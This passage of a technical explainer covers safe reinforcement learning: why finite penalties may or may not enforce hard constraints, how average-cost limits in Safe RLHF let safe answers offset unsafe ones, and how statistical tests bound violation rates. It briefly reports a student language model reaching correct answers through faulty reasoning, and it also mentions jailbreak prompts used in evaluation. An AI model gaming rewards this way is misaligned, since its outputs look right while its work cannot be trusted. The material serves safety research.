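makes all of them worse than the long way. What remains is the best policy among those that never break the rule, which is exactly what the hard constraint asked for. Raising the penalty further changes nothing, so the engineer doesn't need to know the threshold precisely, only a number that is safely above it.

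A finite penalty can fail when there is no smallest violation probability $p_{\min}$. If the robot can choose only between the shortcut and the long way, there is just one violation probability, but if it can steer freely, there may be no smallest one. Suppose it can clip the corner of the zone to any depth $x$ in metres, gains 1 unit per metre, and breaks the rule with probability $0.0005\,x^2$. The best depth is 10 centimetres with a penalty of 10,000 and 1 millimetre with a penalty of a million. A larger penalty makes the incursion shallower, but no finite penalty removes it, because the risk shrinks faster than the gain close to the edge.

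### Safe value functions

In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) prove a result of this kind for systems that move through many states before they fail. They start from the *viability kernel*, the set of states from which some controller can avoid failure forever. A heavy robot that needs two seconds to brake and is one second from a wall has not failed yet, but it is outside the kernel.

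A controller that stays inside the kernel never incurs the penalty, so its return does not depend on $M$. Outside the kernel, failure is certain. If it always comes within $T$ steps, every path from there incurs the penalty, and discounting multiplies it by at least $\gamma^T$. Raising $M$ therefore lowers the value of every state outside the kernel without limit, but does not change the best safe return inside it. Once $M$ exceeds some finite threshold, leaving the kernel is always worse than staying. Every optimal controller is then safe and earns the highest return that any safe controller can.

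For a system that moves in discrete steps, their threshold is

$$M^* = \left[ R_{\text{out}}\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T+1}}{1-\gamma} + \frac{R_{\text{leave}} - R_{\text{stay}}}{\gamma} - V_{\min} \right]\frac{1}{\gamma^{T}}$$

Here $R_{\text{out}}$ is the highest reward per step outside the kernel, so the first term is the most that an agent could still collect once it can no longer avoid failure. $R_{\text{leave}}$ is the highest reward for an action that does not lead into the kernel, $R_{\text{stay}}$ is the lowest reward for an action that does, and $V_{\min}$ is the best safe controller's return from the worst starting point in the kernel. The formula gives a penalty that is guaranteed to be large enough, though a smaller one may also work.

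The factor $1/\gamma^T$ can be very large. With a discount factor of 0.99, it is 2.7 if failure takes at most 100 steps and about 23,000 if it can take 1,000. Massiani and colleagues give the example of a robot that loses 1 unit of reward per unit of time while it is on a shelf, except at the far end, and gains 1 per unit of time while it is falling off. With their settings and a fall that lasts 1 unit of time, the required penalty is about 4.4. A fall of 5 units raises it to about 295, because the robot collects reward for longer and the penalty for the later crash is discounted more. They advise penalising the earliest event that makes failure inevitable, which for this robot is going over the edge rather than hitting the floor.

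The reward matters just as much. In a second example, a simplified satellite must hold a certain orbit without crashing or drifting out of radio range. If the only reward is for being at the target, any penalty above zero is enough. If the designer rewards the satellite for being near the right height at any speed, a common shortcut in reward design, the penalty has to be 111 times the reward per step. This second reward also goes to a satellite passing through the right height on its way to a crash. In the warehouse, the equivalent fix is to stop rewarding speed. The robot then gains nothing from its shortcut, and even a small penalty keeps it out.

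The theorem assumes that the current state and action completely determine the next state, which is not true in the warehouse because people come and go at random. A robot that enters the zone has a 1 in 2,000 chance of a violation, so the penalty counts at only 1/2,000 of its size, and the calculation again includes Besanson's $p$. Massiani and colleagues expect their result to extend to random disturbances if the kernel is replaced by a smaller set, from which the controller can avoid failure whatever disturbances occur. The long way round lies in such a set. Where no such set exists, they expect penalties to do harm and recommend a limit on risk instead.

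Their result also applies only when the permitted risk is zero. Suppose the limit is 0.0001 violations per trip. The best policy is to take the shortcut on one trip in five, chosen at random, but no penalty makes this the only optimal policy. With a penalty below 1,999, the robot always takes the shortcut, and with a higher one it never does. At exactly 1,999, every mixture of the two routes is equally good, including taking the shortcut on every trip, which exceeds the limit.

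### Exact penalties in convex problems

Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, describe the 2021 theorem as an instance of an *exact penalty*, a term from optimisation for a penalty that gives the constrained solution at a finite weight. The classic case is to minimise a function $f(x)$ subject to $g(x)\le 0$, where both functions are convex, or bowl-shaped, and at least one $x$ satisfies the constraint with room to spare. If $x^*$ is the solution, there is a multiplier $\lambda^*$ such that $f(x)+\lambda^* g(x)$ is never below $f(x^*)$. Now charge $M$ per unit of violation, with $M > \lambda^*$. For any $x$ that breaks the constraint,

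$$f(x) + M\,g(x) \;>\; f(x) + \lambda^* g(x) \;\ge\; f(x^*)$$

so breaking it never pays.

Suppose a robot would ideally drive at 1 metre per second but has a limit of 0.5, and its loss is $(v-1)^2$. The multiplier is 1, so a penalty of 2 for each metre per second over the limit makes the best speed exactly 0.5.

The result changes if the engineer squares the excess. With a penalty of $M(v-0.5)^2$ above the limit, the best speed is

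$$v = 0.5 + \frac{0.5}{1+M}$$

which is 0.55 for a weight of 9, 0.505 for a weight of 99, and above 0.5 for every finite weight. A squared penalty is flat at the limit, so the first sliver of speeding is practically free while the gain from it is not. Smooth penalties are popular because a gradient-based training program copes badly with the kink in the linear version, but a smooth penalty of this kind is exact only in the limit of infinite weight. The fire-door example had the same flaw. With squared slack, a ninefold weight on the rule about people still left the robot at 0.53. With linear slack, the heavier rule would have held exactly.

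One remedy is to keep the squared term for speed and use a multiplier to enforce the limit precisely. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) adds a squared penalty that applies only above the cost limit, and scales it down where cost is very sensitive to changes in the policy, so that the correction doesn't overshoot. Because the squared term vanishes at the limit, the modified problem has the same solutions, in terms of the usual first-order conditions, as the original problem, which still limits average cost.

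The warehouse problem is linear if the choice is what share of trips should use the shortcut, so a penalty above the threshold is exact. The corner-clipping version is also convex, but no finite penalty works there because no depth gives fewer than zero violations, which leaves no room to spare. Curved problems in general need that room, although linear ones don't. Problems are also rarely convex when the unknowns are the weights of a neural network, and Tessler and colleagues say that constraints in practice are non-convex.

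### When the policy must stay varied

Many training methods pay the agent for keeping its choices varied. The measure of variety is *entropy*, which is highest when all actions are equally likely, and a setting called the *temperature*, $\alpha$, fixes how much it is worth. Engineers use it mainly to encourage exploration. The best policy under such a scheme chooses each action with a probability proportional to

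$$e^{\,q/\alpha}$$

where $q$ is the value of the action. An exponential is never zero. Every action therefore keeps some probability, including the forbidden ones, and no finite penalty can produce a policy that always obeys the rule.

Massiani and colleagues proved in 2025 that, for any temperature above zero and any tolerance $\delta$, every penalty above some finite value makes the policy choose each action that leads out of the viability kernel with probability at most $\delta$. The policy also comes as close as desired to the best one that obeys the rule. The proof assumes a finite number of states and actions and, again, no randomness in the environment.

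The warehouse example illustrates the effect if we assume that the robot chooses its route once per trip and that $q$ is the average value. With a temperature of 1 and a penalty of 10,000, the robot takes the shortcut on 1.8% of trips. Without the entropy bonus, it would never do so at that penalty. Doubling the temperature raises the share to 12%. Reducing the share to 0.1% requires a penalty of about 15,800 at a temperature of 1 and 29,600 at a temperature of 2. A team that tunes the temperature to improve exploration is therefore also changing the policy's safety, perhaps without noticing. The tolerance applies to each decision, so the risk adds up over a run with many decisions.

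Above a finite penalty, the *most likely* action in each state is safe. In the warehouse, this happens once the penalty exceeds 1,999. If the team switches off the randomness after training, so that the robot always takes the most likely action, it stays out of the zone. Massiani and colleagues note that people often deploy policies this way.

The entropy bonus also rewards a policy for varying its actions, so the policy tends to keep away from states near a failure, where fewer actions are safe. In one experiment, a simulated pendulum earned reward for leaning toward an angle it could not hold and received a penalty of 90 for falling past horizontal. Policies trained at higher temperatures kept the pendulum more upright and withstood stronger random disturbances to their actions in testing. A simulated hopping robot also became more robust, but it hopped more slowly, and some policies just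 stood still.

### What goes wrong in training

All these results describe the best policy for a given penalty, but a training program has to find that policy from a finite number of runs.

Suppose the penalty is 10,000, five times the threshold, and the robot tries the shortcut 1,000 times. The chance that none of these trips breaks the rule is $0.9995^{1000}$, or about 61%. In that case the measured value of the shortcut is exactly 1 unit per trip, and it would be the same with a penalty of a billion, because the robot never incurred it. There is also a chance of about 30% that exactly one trip breaks the rule, which lowers the average to −9. The true value is −4, and no average over 1,000 trips can be closer to it than 5 units.

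A larger penalty makes this worse. At 100,000, the true value is −49, and the measured value is usually either 1 or −99. The scatter grows in proportion to the penalty, so with a penalty ten times larger, the robot needs a hundred times as many trips to measure the value with the same precision. Engineers can fill a simulated warehouse with people to make violations common, but then the robot trains under different conditions from those it will meet. Some training programs also clip large rewards and penalties to keep learning stable. If a program caps the penalty at 10, the break-even probability is 1/11, however large a penalty the team configured.

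Large penalties also cause problems when the robot incurs them. If a network has to represent gains of 1 and penalties of 100,000 on the same scale, an error of 0.01% of the penalty is 10 units, far more than the gain from any route. Besanson makes the same point about numerical conditioning. Any penalty above the threshold is enough in theory, but Massiani and colleagues expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice, and engineers can seldom calculate it. They also point out that their proof doesn't hold for neural networks. It requires the values inside and outside the kernel to be independent, but when a network learns a very low value for one state, its estimates for other states change too. A robot could therefore learn to avoid the aisle next to the crossing zone as well. They describe it as an "important open question" whether any finite penalty is enough for this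 kind of policy.

Too large a penalty can make a policy overly cautious. Tessler and colleagues trained simulated robots with a 25% limit on average torque. One of them, Walker2d, met the limit without any penalty, at 24.6%, and earned a reward of 3,364. With a fixed penalty weight of 100, its torque fell to 17.8% and its reward fell by 92%, to 266. On the four-legged Ant, the same weight cut torque from 36.7% to 16.7% but reduced the reward by only 27%. An engineer cannot tell from the penalty itself which of the two outcomes to expect. Eight years later, Belouadah and colleagues still list overly conservative policies and persistent violations as the two usual results of a badly tuned penalty.

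Even a penalty that appears to work in training may fail afterwards. Tabas and Zhang (2021) gave an early demonstration of this in *Computationally Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning for Power Systems*, using a simulated power grid with three generators, three changing loads and three controllable sources such as batteries. The generators' rotor angles had to stay within 0.1 radians of their normal values. They trained one controller with a penalty proportional to the total violation and tuned the penalty's weight by hand, because too low a weight gave no incentive to comply and too high a weight could stop training from converging.

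During 200 training episodes of 100 steps each, this controller broke the limit at first and later learned to stay within it. It broke the limit again when tested on a new sequence of load changes. A second controller, restricted by design to actions that were safe according to a model of the grid, stayed within the limit from the same starting point and under the same disturbances. Tabas and Zhang explain that training covers only a limited number of disturbances, and that it is hard to infer from a low cost on those how a neural network will respond to others. They present a single illustrative run and no violation rates, so their result shows that this failure can happen but not how often.

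Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr (2024) ran a more systematic check in *POLICEd RL*, training two controllers to balance a simulated pendulum on a cart with the same penalties for violations. The rule was that the pendulum must not tip further while it leans between 0.1 and 0.2 radians. One controller was an ordinary neural network. The other was built so that its output was a linear function plus a constant throughout a buffer region in front of the limit. Checking the corners of that region is therefore enough to prove that the controller pushes the pendulum back everywhere inside it.

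Both controllers reached the maximum reward of 1,000, so they would have looked equally good on reward alone. The second satisfied the push-back condition across the whole region by episode 1,180 and stopped training. The ordinary network never satisfied it across the whole region, and its reward dropped sharply whenever training turned to the constraint. The condition is stricter than the rule, so a network that fails it somewhere in the region may still keep the pendulum from tipping.

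## Limits on average cost and rules for every run

Suppose a language model answers two prompts, and a scoring program gives each answer a cost. A cost above zero means the answer is unsafe. The first answer gets −3 and the second +2, so the average is −0.5, which is within a limit of zero even though the second answer is unsafe. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this *safety compensation* in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*.

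In the warehouse example, the cost of a trip was never negative, so safe trips could lower the average but not cancel out a violation. Here a safe answer has a negative cost, so it can offset an unsafe one. If every safe answer had a cost of −3 and every unsafe answer a cost of +2, a model could give unsafe answers to 60% of prompts and still average exactly zero.

### Safe RLHF

Developers often tune language models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model trains to score well with the reward model. Each answer to a prompt is one run of the policy. Safe RLHF, which Dai, Pan and colleagues introduced in 2023, brought the average cost limit into this procedure. It adds a cost model, which learns from people's judgements of harm. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues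 (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, give its training problem in this form:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[c(x,y)\big]\le \kappa$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is an answer, and $r$ and $c$ are the scores from the two models. The middle term penalizes the policy for moving away from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the language model as it was before this stage. Safe RLHF solves the problem with PPO-Lagrangian, which adjusts a multiplier during training.

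The cost model places an imaginary borderline answer at zero for each prompt and scores real answers relative to it. A cost of −10 therefore means that an answer is far from the borderline on the model's own scale. The credit for that answer doesn't correspond to any harm it prevented.

Chittepu and colleagues also prove that if the multiplier is above zero at the optimum, the expected cost equals the limit exactly. So when the limit is zero and affects the best policy, that policy gives some unsafe answers, whose positive costs balance the negative costs of safe ones, unless every answer costs exactly zero. They describe the safety claim of Safe RLHF, which their own method inherits, as a "soft-constraint interpretation". Some successors replace the average. HC-RLHF uses a high-confidence statistical guarantee, and RAD uses a condition on the whole distribution of costs.

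Compensation can also make a policy worse during training. Once very safe answers have pulled the average below the limit, the multiplier falls, which reduces the penalty for unsafe answers. Peng and colleagues saw this in their PPO-Lagrangian runs, where the number of unsafe answers rose even though the policy satisfied the overall constraint.

### Removing the credit

Their remedy, *Rectified Policy Optimization* (RePO), sets every negative cost to zero before taking the average:

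$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(c(x,y),\,0)\big] \le 0$$

For the two answers above, this average is (0 + 2)/2 = 1, which is over the limit. Since no term can be negative, the average is zero only if the policy has no chance of giving an unsafe answer. Peng and colleagues prove that the new problem is equivalent to requiring a safe answer to every prompt.

RePO splits each batch of answers by the sign of their cost. It scores safe answers only on helpfulness. For unsafe ones, it subtracts $\lambda$ times the cost term from the reward term and divides the result by $1+\lambda$ to keep the two groups on a similar scale. The weight $\lambda$ grows with the average rectified cost and never falls, so a run of safe answers does not reduce the penalty for the next unsafe one.

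The proof lets $\lambda$ grow without limit, but the working algorithm caps it to keep training under control. The cap brings back the problem with policies that must stay varied, because the best policy that Chittepu and colleagues derive for a fixed multiplier has the same exponential form. With $\beta$ = 1 and $\lambda$ = 5, a rectified cost of 2 lowers the odds of an unsafe answer relative to an equally helpful safe one by a factor of about 22,000, but not to zero.

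Peng and colleagues compared the methods on two small language models, Alpaca-7B and Llama3.2-3B. Both methods used the same reward and cost models in training. The results in the last column come from a different set of prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Model | Training | Average cost | Safe answers (cost model) | Safe answers (GPT-4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | none | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
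| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama3.2-3B | none | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

With Safe RLHF, Alpaca has an average cost of −12.50, well under the limit of zero, but still gives unsafe answers to 9.42% of the prompts. The average guarantees little by itself. Even if no answer could score below −20, an average of −12.50 would rule out only an unsafe share above 37.5%.

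RePO cuts the unsafe share to 3.92%. Its answers are slightly more helpful than the original model's, while Safe RLHF's are slightly less helpful. But the cost model that graded these answers also supplied the training signal, so its grades favor both methods. RePO still wins by a wide margin in GPT-4's evaluation, though GPT-4 rates 28% of the answers unsafe. RePO's average cost is also lower, so some of the improvement may come from stronger pressure toward safety in general. Either way, the trained model is far from satisfying the rule in the theorem.

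### What "certifiable" covers

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, keep the average limit and drop the adjustable multiplier. Their method, CS-RLHF, maximises

$$J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\max\big(0,\; J_C(\pi)-\kappa\big)$$

with a fixed $\lambda$, where $J_R$ and $J_C$ are the average reward and the average cost. This looks much like RePO, but the averaging now comes first. With costs of −3 and +2 and a limit of zero, CS-RLHF would charge nothing, because the average is already below the limit. (Its own cost model gives scores between 0 and 1, so in practice safe answers dilute unsafe ones instead of cancelling them.)

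Pandit and colleagues call harmlessness non-negotiable in this design, but they state that the objective enforces safety "in expectation (not per-sample)". Their theorem says that the best policy for this objective exceeds the cost limit by at most $\epsilon$ on average if $\lambda$ is at least $R_{\max}/\epsilon$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible size of a reward. A policy that obeys the limit incurs no penalty, so the best policy can exceed the limit only if its extra reward is at least $\lambda$ times the excess. Since the extra reward is bounded, a large $\lambda$ allows only a small excess. If rewards can be as low as $-R_{\max}$, the average rewards of two policies can differ by up to $2R_{\max}$, and the argument seems to need a $\lambda$ twice as large as the stated minimum.

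With $R_{\max}$ = 10 and $\epsilon$ = 0.01, the stated weight is 1,000. The experiments used a moderate fixed weight instead, and the algorithm doesn't use $R_{\max}$. The theorem also concerns the best policy, which a training run may not find. "Certifiable" therefore applies only to the average score that a learned classifier gives the best policy under a sufficiently large penalty, not to any single answer or to the average score of the model that Pandit and colleagues trained.

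That model did do much better than Safe RLHF on 120 *jailbreak* prompts, which people write to get around a model's safeguards. It gave 14 unsafe answers and Safe RLHF gave 98, according to the CS-RLHF cost model. Human reviewers checked its answers to 1,000 test prompts. The cost model had passed 898 of those answers, and the reviewers judged 56 of the 898 unsafe.

The paper criticizes the older cost model from Safe RLHF, which learns from both safe-or-unsafe labels and comparisons between answers. Five answers to a prompt yield five labels but ten comparisons, and a harmless answer that loses its comparisons to even safer ones can end up with a cost above zero. In one case, a novelist asked how a character could pick a lock, and the answer was to call a locksmith or wait. The older model scored this answer 0.80, or unsafe, and the new one scored it 0.05. An average of such scores can be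 misleading even before any compensation takes place.

Pandit and colleagues reject a limit on every answer because training would then have to control the single worst answer, and they expect such training to be brittle. RePO partly avoids this objection because its rectified cost is still an average that ordinary algorithms can reduce.

### Two runs with the same total

Compensation can also happen within a single run. Zimmer, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link*, study this in small language models that learn mathematical reasoning from a larger "teacher". A student that trains on correct final answers alone can learn to reach them by bad reasoning. One student calculated 4.7619 and rounded it up to the correct answer, 5. The usual remedy is a penalty for each word or word fragment to which the teacher assigns a low probability. The penalties add up over the whole solution,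 so a student can offset one bad step with a lot of text to which the teacher assigns a high probability.

Their counterexample needs only two runs of two steps each. The rule is that the average cost so far must never exceed 1.

| Run | Costs | Average after each step | Reward | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, then 1 | 1, then 1 | 1 | $1 - 2\lambda$ |
| B | 2, then 0 | 2, then 1 | $1+\epsilon$ | $1+\epsilon-2\lambda$ |

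Run A obeys the rule and run B breaks it at the first step. Both have a total cost of 2, so the multiplier $\lambda$ subtracts the same penalty from each, and B stays ahead by $\epsilon$ at every value of $\lambda$. A larger penalty eventually stopped the warehouse robot from taking the shortcut, but it makes no difference here because adding up the costs removes the information that separates the two runs.

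The counterexample depends on how the cost is defined. If the cost of a step were only the amount above 1, run A would have a cost of 0 and run B a cost of 1, and any multiplier above $\epsilon$ would favour A. Zimmer and colleagues use a penalty themselves, but they apply it as soon as the running average crosses the limit. They prove that the best policy obeys the limit with probability 1 as the penalty goes to infinity. In their experiments, the penalty was 20 and the maximum reward was 1.

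Their rule still allows some compensation. Costs of 0 and then 2 give running averages of 0 and 1, so that run passes, while the same costs in the opposite order fail. A student can therefore offset a later error by keeping costs low beforehand, but it can't make up for an early error afterward. With a limit of $d$ on the running average, the hundredth step can have a cost of up to $100d$ if every earlier step had a cost of 0. A separate limit on each step would prevent this.

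On GSM-Symbolic, a set of school-level maths problems, a student model trained only on final answers got 76.24% right, but only 1% of its solutions stayed within the limit Zimmer and colleagues used for testing. With their method, it got 76.14% right and 83.88% of its solutions stayed within the limit. With an ordinary penalty, the highest accuracy at similar compliance was 70.68%. Reasoning improved less. Another language model judged 65.82% of the new method's solutions correct throughout, against 64.36% without any penalty. Zimmer and colleagues report that almost all solutions satisfied the constraint during training, but only about 80% did in testing. For a Llama student on harder problems, 57% did so in testing.

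### From whole runs to averages

A rule for whole runs may tolerate a small risk, for example by requiring that 99% of runs stay safe from start to finish. Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*, define safety in this way. If $S_0$ is the set of safe states, the policy must satisfy

$$\mathbb{P}\big(s_t\in S_0 \text{ for every } t\big)\;\ge\; 1-\delta$$

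A team can estimate this probability from sample runs. But without knowing how the system moves from state to state, it has no straightforward way to improve a policy against it. Paternain and colleagues therefore average the probability of being safe over the $T+1$ steps of a run:

$$\frac{1}{T+1}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\mathbb{P}\big(s_t\in S_0\big)\;\ge\; 1-\delta$$

The left side is now a sum over steps, which ordinary algorithms can handle. Every policy that meets the original requirement also meets this one, but the reverse is not true. With 100 steps and $\delta$ = 0.01, a policy that spends exactly one step of every run in an unsafe state meets this requirement even though it breaks the rule in every run.

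Tightening the limit from $1-\delta$ to $1-\delta/(T+1)$ fixes this. The expected number of unsafe steps per run is then at most $\delta$, and so is the probability of having any unsafe step, so any policy that meets the tighter limit satisfies the original requirement. For 100 steps and $\delta = 0.01$, the permitted share of unsafe steps drops from 1% to 0.01%.

This can be stricter than necessary. If every unsafe run has ten unsafe steps, the tighter limit allows only 0.1% of runs to be unsafe, while the original rule allowed 1%. There may also be no policy that meets the tighter limit. Paternain and colleagues assume that some policy keeps entire runs safe with probability at least $1-\delta/(T+1)$, or 99.99% in this example, and their training method requires that a slightly safer one exist.

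### Cheap late violations

For tasks without a fixed end, the usual practice is to discount the cost along with the reward. Suppose that each unsafe step has a cost of 1, the discount factor is 0.99, and the expected discounted total must stay below 0.01. A violation at step 459 then adds less than 0.01 to the total. A policy that is certain to break the rule once, at step 459 or later, therefore meets the limit. So does a policy that enters the unsafe area at step 917 and never leaves.

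Tightening the limit protects a run only up to a chosen step. To keep runs safe through step $T$ with probability $1-\delta$, Paternain and colleagues in effect lower the limit on the discounted total to $\delta\gamma^{T}$. For $\delta$ = 0.01 and $T$ = 100, that is about 0.0037. The first 100 steps are then safe with probability 0.99, but the limit still allows a policy that is certain to violate the rule once at step 559 or later. For $T$ = 1,000, the limit is about 0.0000004, which would be hard to distinguish from zero in any experiment.

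Discounting is exactly right in one situation, when a run has the same chance of ending after every step. Paternain and colleagues point out that a discounted sum is equivalent to an ordinary sum over a run of random length. A factor of 0.99 corresponds to a 1% chance of ending after each step, so the average run lasts 100 steps and only about 1% of runs reach step 459. Late violations should then count for little because they seldom happen. A robot that always works a shift of 1,000 steps doesn't fit this description, and discounting makes the end of its shift less safe.

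### "Hard violation" in regret theory

Regret theory studies how much an algorithm loses while it is still learning, compared with the best policy it could have used from the start. Papers in this field also add up constraint violations over the $K$ episodes of training, and some of them report a "hard" violation. The word means something different there. Yu, Wei and Lee (2026), in *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs*, define both totals:

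$$\text{Violation} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(J_C(\pi_k)-\kappa\big), \qquad \text{Violation}_{\text{hard}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\big(0,\;J_C(\pi_k)-\kappa\big)$$

where $\pi_k$ is the policy in episode $k$. With a limit of 0.001, suppose that the expected cost alternates between 0.002 and 0. The first total is zero after every second episode, because each cautious episode cancels a risky one. The hard total has no such cancelling and reaches 0.5 after 1,000 episodes.

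But each term is still an expected cost. The warehouse robot that always takes the shortcut has an expected cost of 0.0005 per trip, which is below the limit, so its hard violation stays at zero even though it breaks the rule about once every 2,000 trips.

Yu and colleagues prove that, for problems with a certain linear structure, the hard total over $K$ episodes grows at most roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{K}$, even if the rewards and constraints change from episode to episode. If the constant were 1, the total could reach 100 after 10,000 episodes and 1,000 after a million. The average excess per episode would fall from 0.01 to 0.001, so the policies improve, but the total may keep growing.

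Their algorithm doesn't need a policy whose cost is strictly below the limit, so it also works when the limit is zero. If each violation has a cost of 1, the hard total is then the expected number of violations so far. A bound of $\sqrt{K}$ on that number is useful, but a safety officer who read "hard constraint" in the specification would probably expect no violations.

### When an average is the right limit

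A limit on the average may be right for harms that add up. If only a plant's total emissions for the month matter, a clean day offsets a dirty one. The torque limit that Tessler and colleagues gave their simulated robots also makes sense if the concern is wear or energy use. A collision with a person is different because careful trips don't undo it.

Averages are also easy to measure and control. A thousand trips give a usable estimate of an average cost, and more trips improve it. Chittepu and colleagues prove that raising the multiplier never raises the expected cost of the best policy. This lets them find the right multiplier by repeatedly halving a search interval, using a small set of prompts and no retraining. They warn, however, that the multiplier may be off if users send a different mix of prompts. With signed costs, a batch of easy, harmless prompts is enough to bring the average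 down.

A limit of zero on average cost is as strict as the original rule if costs can't be negative, as in RePO and the warehouse. However, the policy has to meet the limit exactly, because even the robot that takes the shortcut on every trip has an expected cost of only 0.0005.

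## What statistical tests can show about a trained policy

A violation rate of 0.0005 is hard to tell apart from zero, so a team has to measure its trained policy to find out which rate it has. In a *safety test*, the team freezes the policy before it goes into use, runs it many times on fresh data and counts the violations. The count reflects whatever went wrong in training, such as a badly tuned penalty or a run that never converged. The team doesn't need to see inside the policy, so the test also works when a supplier delivers the policy as a sealed program, a situation that *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) addresses.

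No finite number of runs can show that a policy will never violate a hard rule. Tests can only support the weaker claim that violations occur at or below a certain rate, with a given level of confidence and under specified conditions.

### How many clean trips it takes

Suppose a policy has violation probability $p$ and the runs are independent. The chance that $n$ runs are all clean is $(1-p)^n$, which shrinks as $p$ grows. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for $p$ gives

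$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If a policy completes $n$ independent runs without a violation, the team can state with 95% confidence that its violation probability per run is at most $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, which is close to $3/n$ for large $n$. A policy with a higher violation probability would complete all $n$ runs without a violation less than 5% of the time.

For the warehouse robot, 1,000 clean trips give an upper bound of 0.3% on the probability of a violation per trip. A robot that takes the shortcut on every trip has a violation probability of 0.05%, so the record can't rule out such a robot. Lowering the bound to 0.05% would take 5,990 clean trips, or 60 days at 100 trips a day. Lowering it to one in a million would take about 3 million clean trips, or 82 years.

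The 95% refers to the test procedure, not to the particular robot. Suppose the team trains 20 policies that all take the shortcut every time, and tests each one separately on 5,990 trips. Each has a 5% chance of a clean record, so there is a 64% chance that at least one passes, even though it is no safer than the others.

A good policy can also fail a test that allows no violations. A robot with a 0.01% chance of a violation per trip, a fifth of the limit, has a 45% chance of breaking the rule at least once in 5,990 trips and so failing the test.

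### When some runs break the rule

The *Clopper-Pearson interval* extends the same reasoning to records with violations. If $k$ of $n$ runs break the rule, the upper bound is the value of $p$ at which $k$ or fewer violations would have probability $\delta$:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{n}{j}\, p^j (1-p)^{n-j} = \delta$$

With $k = 0$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this is the formula for a clean record. A robot that breaks the rule 5 times in 10,000 trips has a measured rate of 0.05% and an upper bound of 0.105%. The table shows roughly how many trips are needed for a given bound at 95% confidence, if the team chooses that number beforehand.

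| Bound | Trips, no violation | Trips, one violation |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 470 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,740 |
| 0.05% | 5,990 | 9,490 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 47,400 |
| 0.0001% | 3.0 million | 4.7 million |

*Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) recommends this interval because its stated confidence level holds whatever the true rate is. Many software tools instead use approximations whose confidence level holds only on average over all possible rates. The upper bound of the textbook version, the Wald interval, is the measured rate plus a multiple of its estimated standard error. If no violations are observed, both numbers are zero, so the upper bound is zero too, even after only ten trips. A robot that always takes the shortcut has a 61% chance of completing 1,000 trips without a violation, and the Wald interval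 would then give a false upper bound of zero.

Other methods are correct but need more trips than necessary. The Okamoto bound, also known as the Hoeffding bound, holds for every violation rate but has the same width whether violations are rare or common. Even with no violations, it needs about 6 million trips to reach a bound of 0.05%, a thousand times as many as Clopper-Pearson.

GS and colleagues applied the interval to 12 policies from four training algorithms on three simulated robot tasks, using 10,000 episodes per policy. An episode counted as a failure if the robot didn't complete its task or if its total cost exceeded 100. They combined the two criteria because a robot that ends its episodes early has little time to break any rule. A policy passed if the upper bound on its failure rate was at most 5%.

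Only two of the 12 policies passed under ideal conditions, both trained with TRPO-Lagrangian, a relative of PPO-Lagrangian. One, on a four-legged robot, never exceeded the cost budget in 10,000 episodes, which puts an upper bound of about 0.04% on its violation rate. The same algorithm narrowly failed on the car task, with a failure rate of 4.6% and an upper bound of 5.1%. Training on that task aimed for an average cost of at most 25, but the finished policy averaged about 29.

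Each additional rule or condition adds another chance that a bound is wrong. If a team bounds 20 rules with 95% confidence each, the error chances could add up to 100%, so the team can't claim any confidence that all 20 bounds hold. The usual remedy is to divide the permitted error among the bounds, as GS and colleagues do. If the total permitted error is 5%, each of the 20 rules gets 0.25%, and a bound of 0.05% then requires 11,980 clean trips instead of 5,990. The team can use the same trips for all the rules.

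### Runs that resemble each other

All these bounds assume independent runs. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (Huang, 2026) gives an example of how much this can matter. It examines 456 recorded runs of a language-model agent that did customer service for a simulated phone company. The agent never broke the rule allowing at most one tool call per message, so with $n = 456$, the bound is 0.66%.

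However, the 456 runs covered only 114 tasks, with four attempts at each. An agent that completes a task once without breaking the rule will probably do so again, so the other three attempts add little information. Huang therefore treats the tasks as the independent units, which gives a bound of 2.6%, and calls the lower figure optimistic. The 2.6% bounds the chance that a task produces a violation in any of its four attempts, and the rate per run cannot be higher than that.

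The same problem arises in the warehouse if the team collects its 1,000 clean trips over ten days and violations depend mainly on who is working that day. In the worst case, the evidence amounts to ten clean days, which shows only that at most 26% of days contain a violation. More trips on those same days would hardly help. A team can't reset a real warehouse between trips, but in a simulator it can avoid the problem by starting each run from a newly drawn state with new random disturbances, as GS and colleagues do.

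### Checking the results along the way

Suppose the team plans for 5,990 clean trips, but the robot breaks the rule on trip 4,000. The team could extend the test to 9,490 trips, which is enough for a bound of 0.05% with one violation, and then to about 12,590 after a second violation. Each of these tests would be valid if the team had chosen it at the start, but using them in sequence gives an unsafe robot several chances to pass. For a robot that always takes the shortcut, the chance of passing rises from 5% to 7.6% with one extension and 9.4% with two. If the team kept extending the test after each further violation, the robot would eventually pass.

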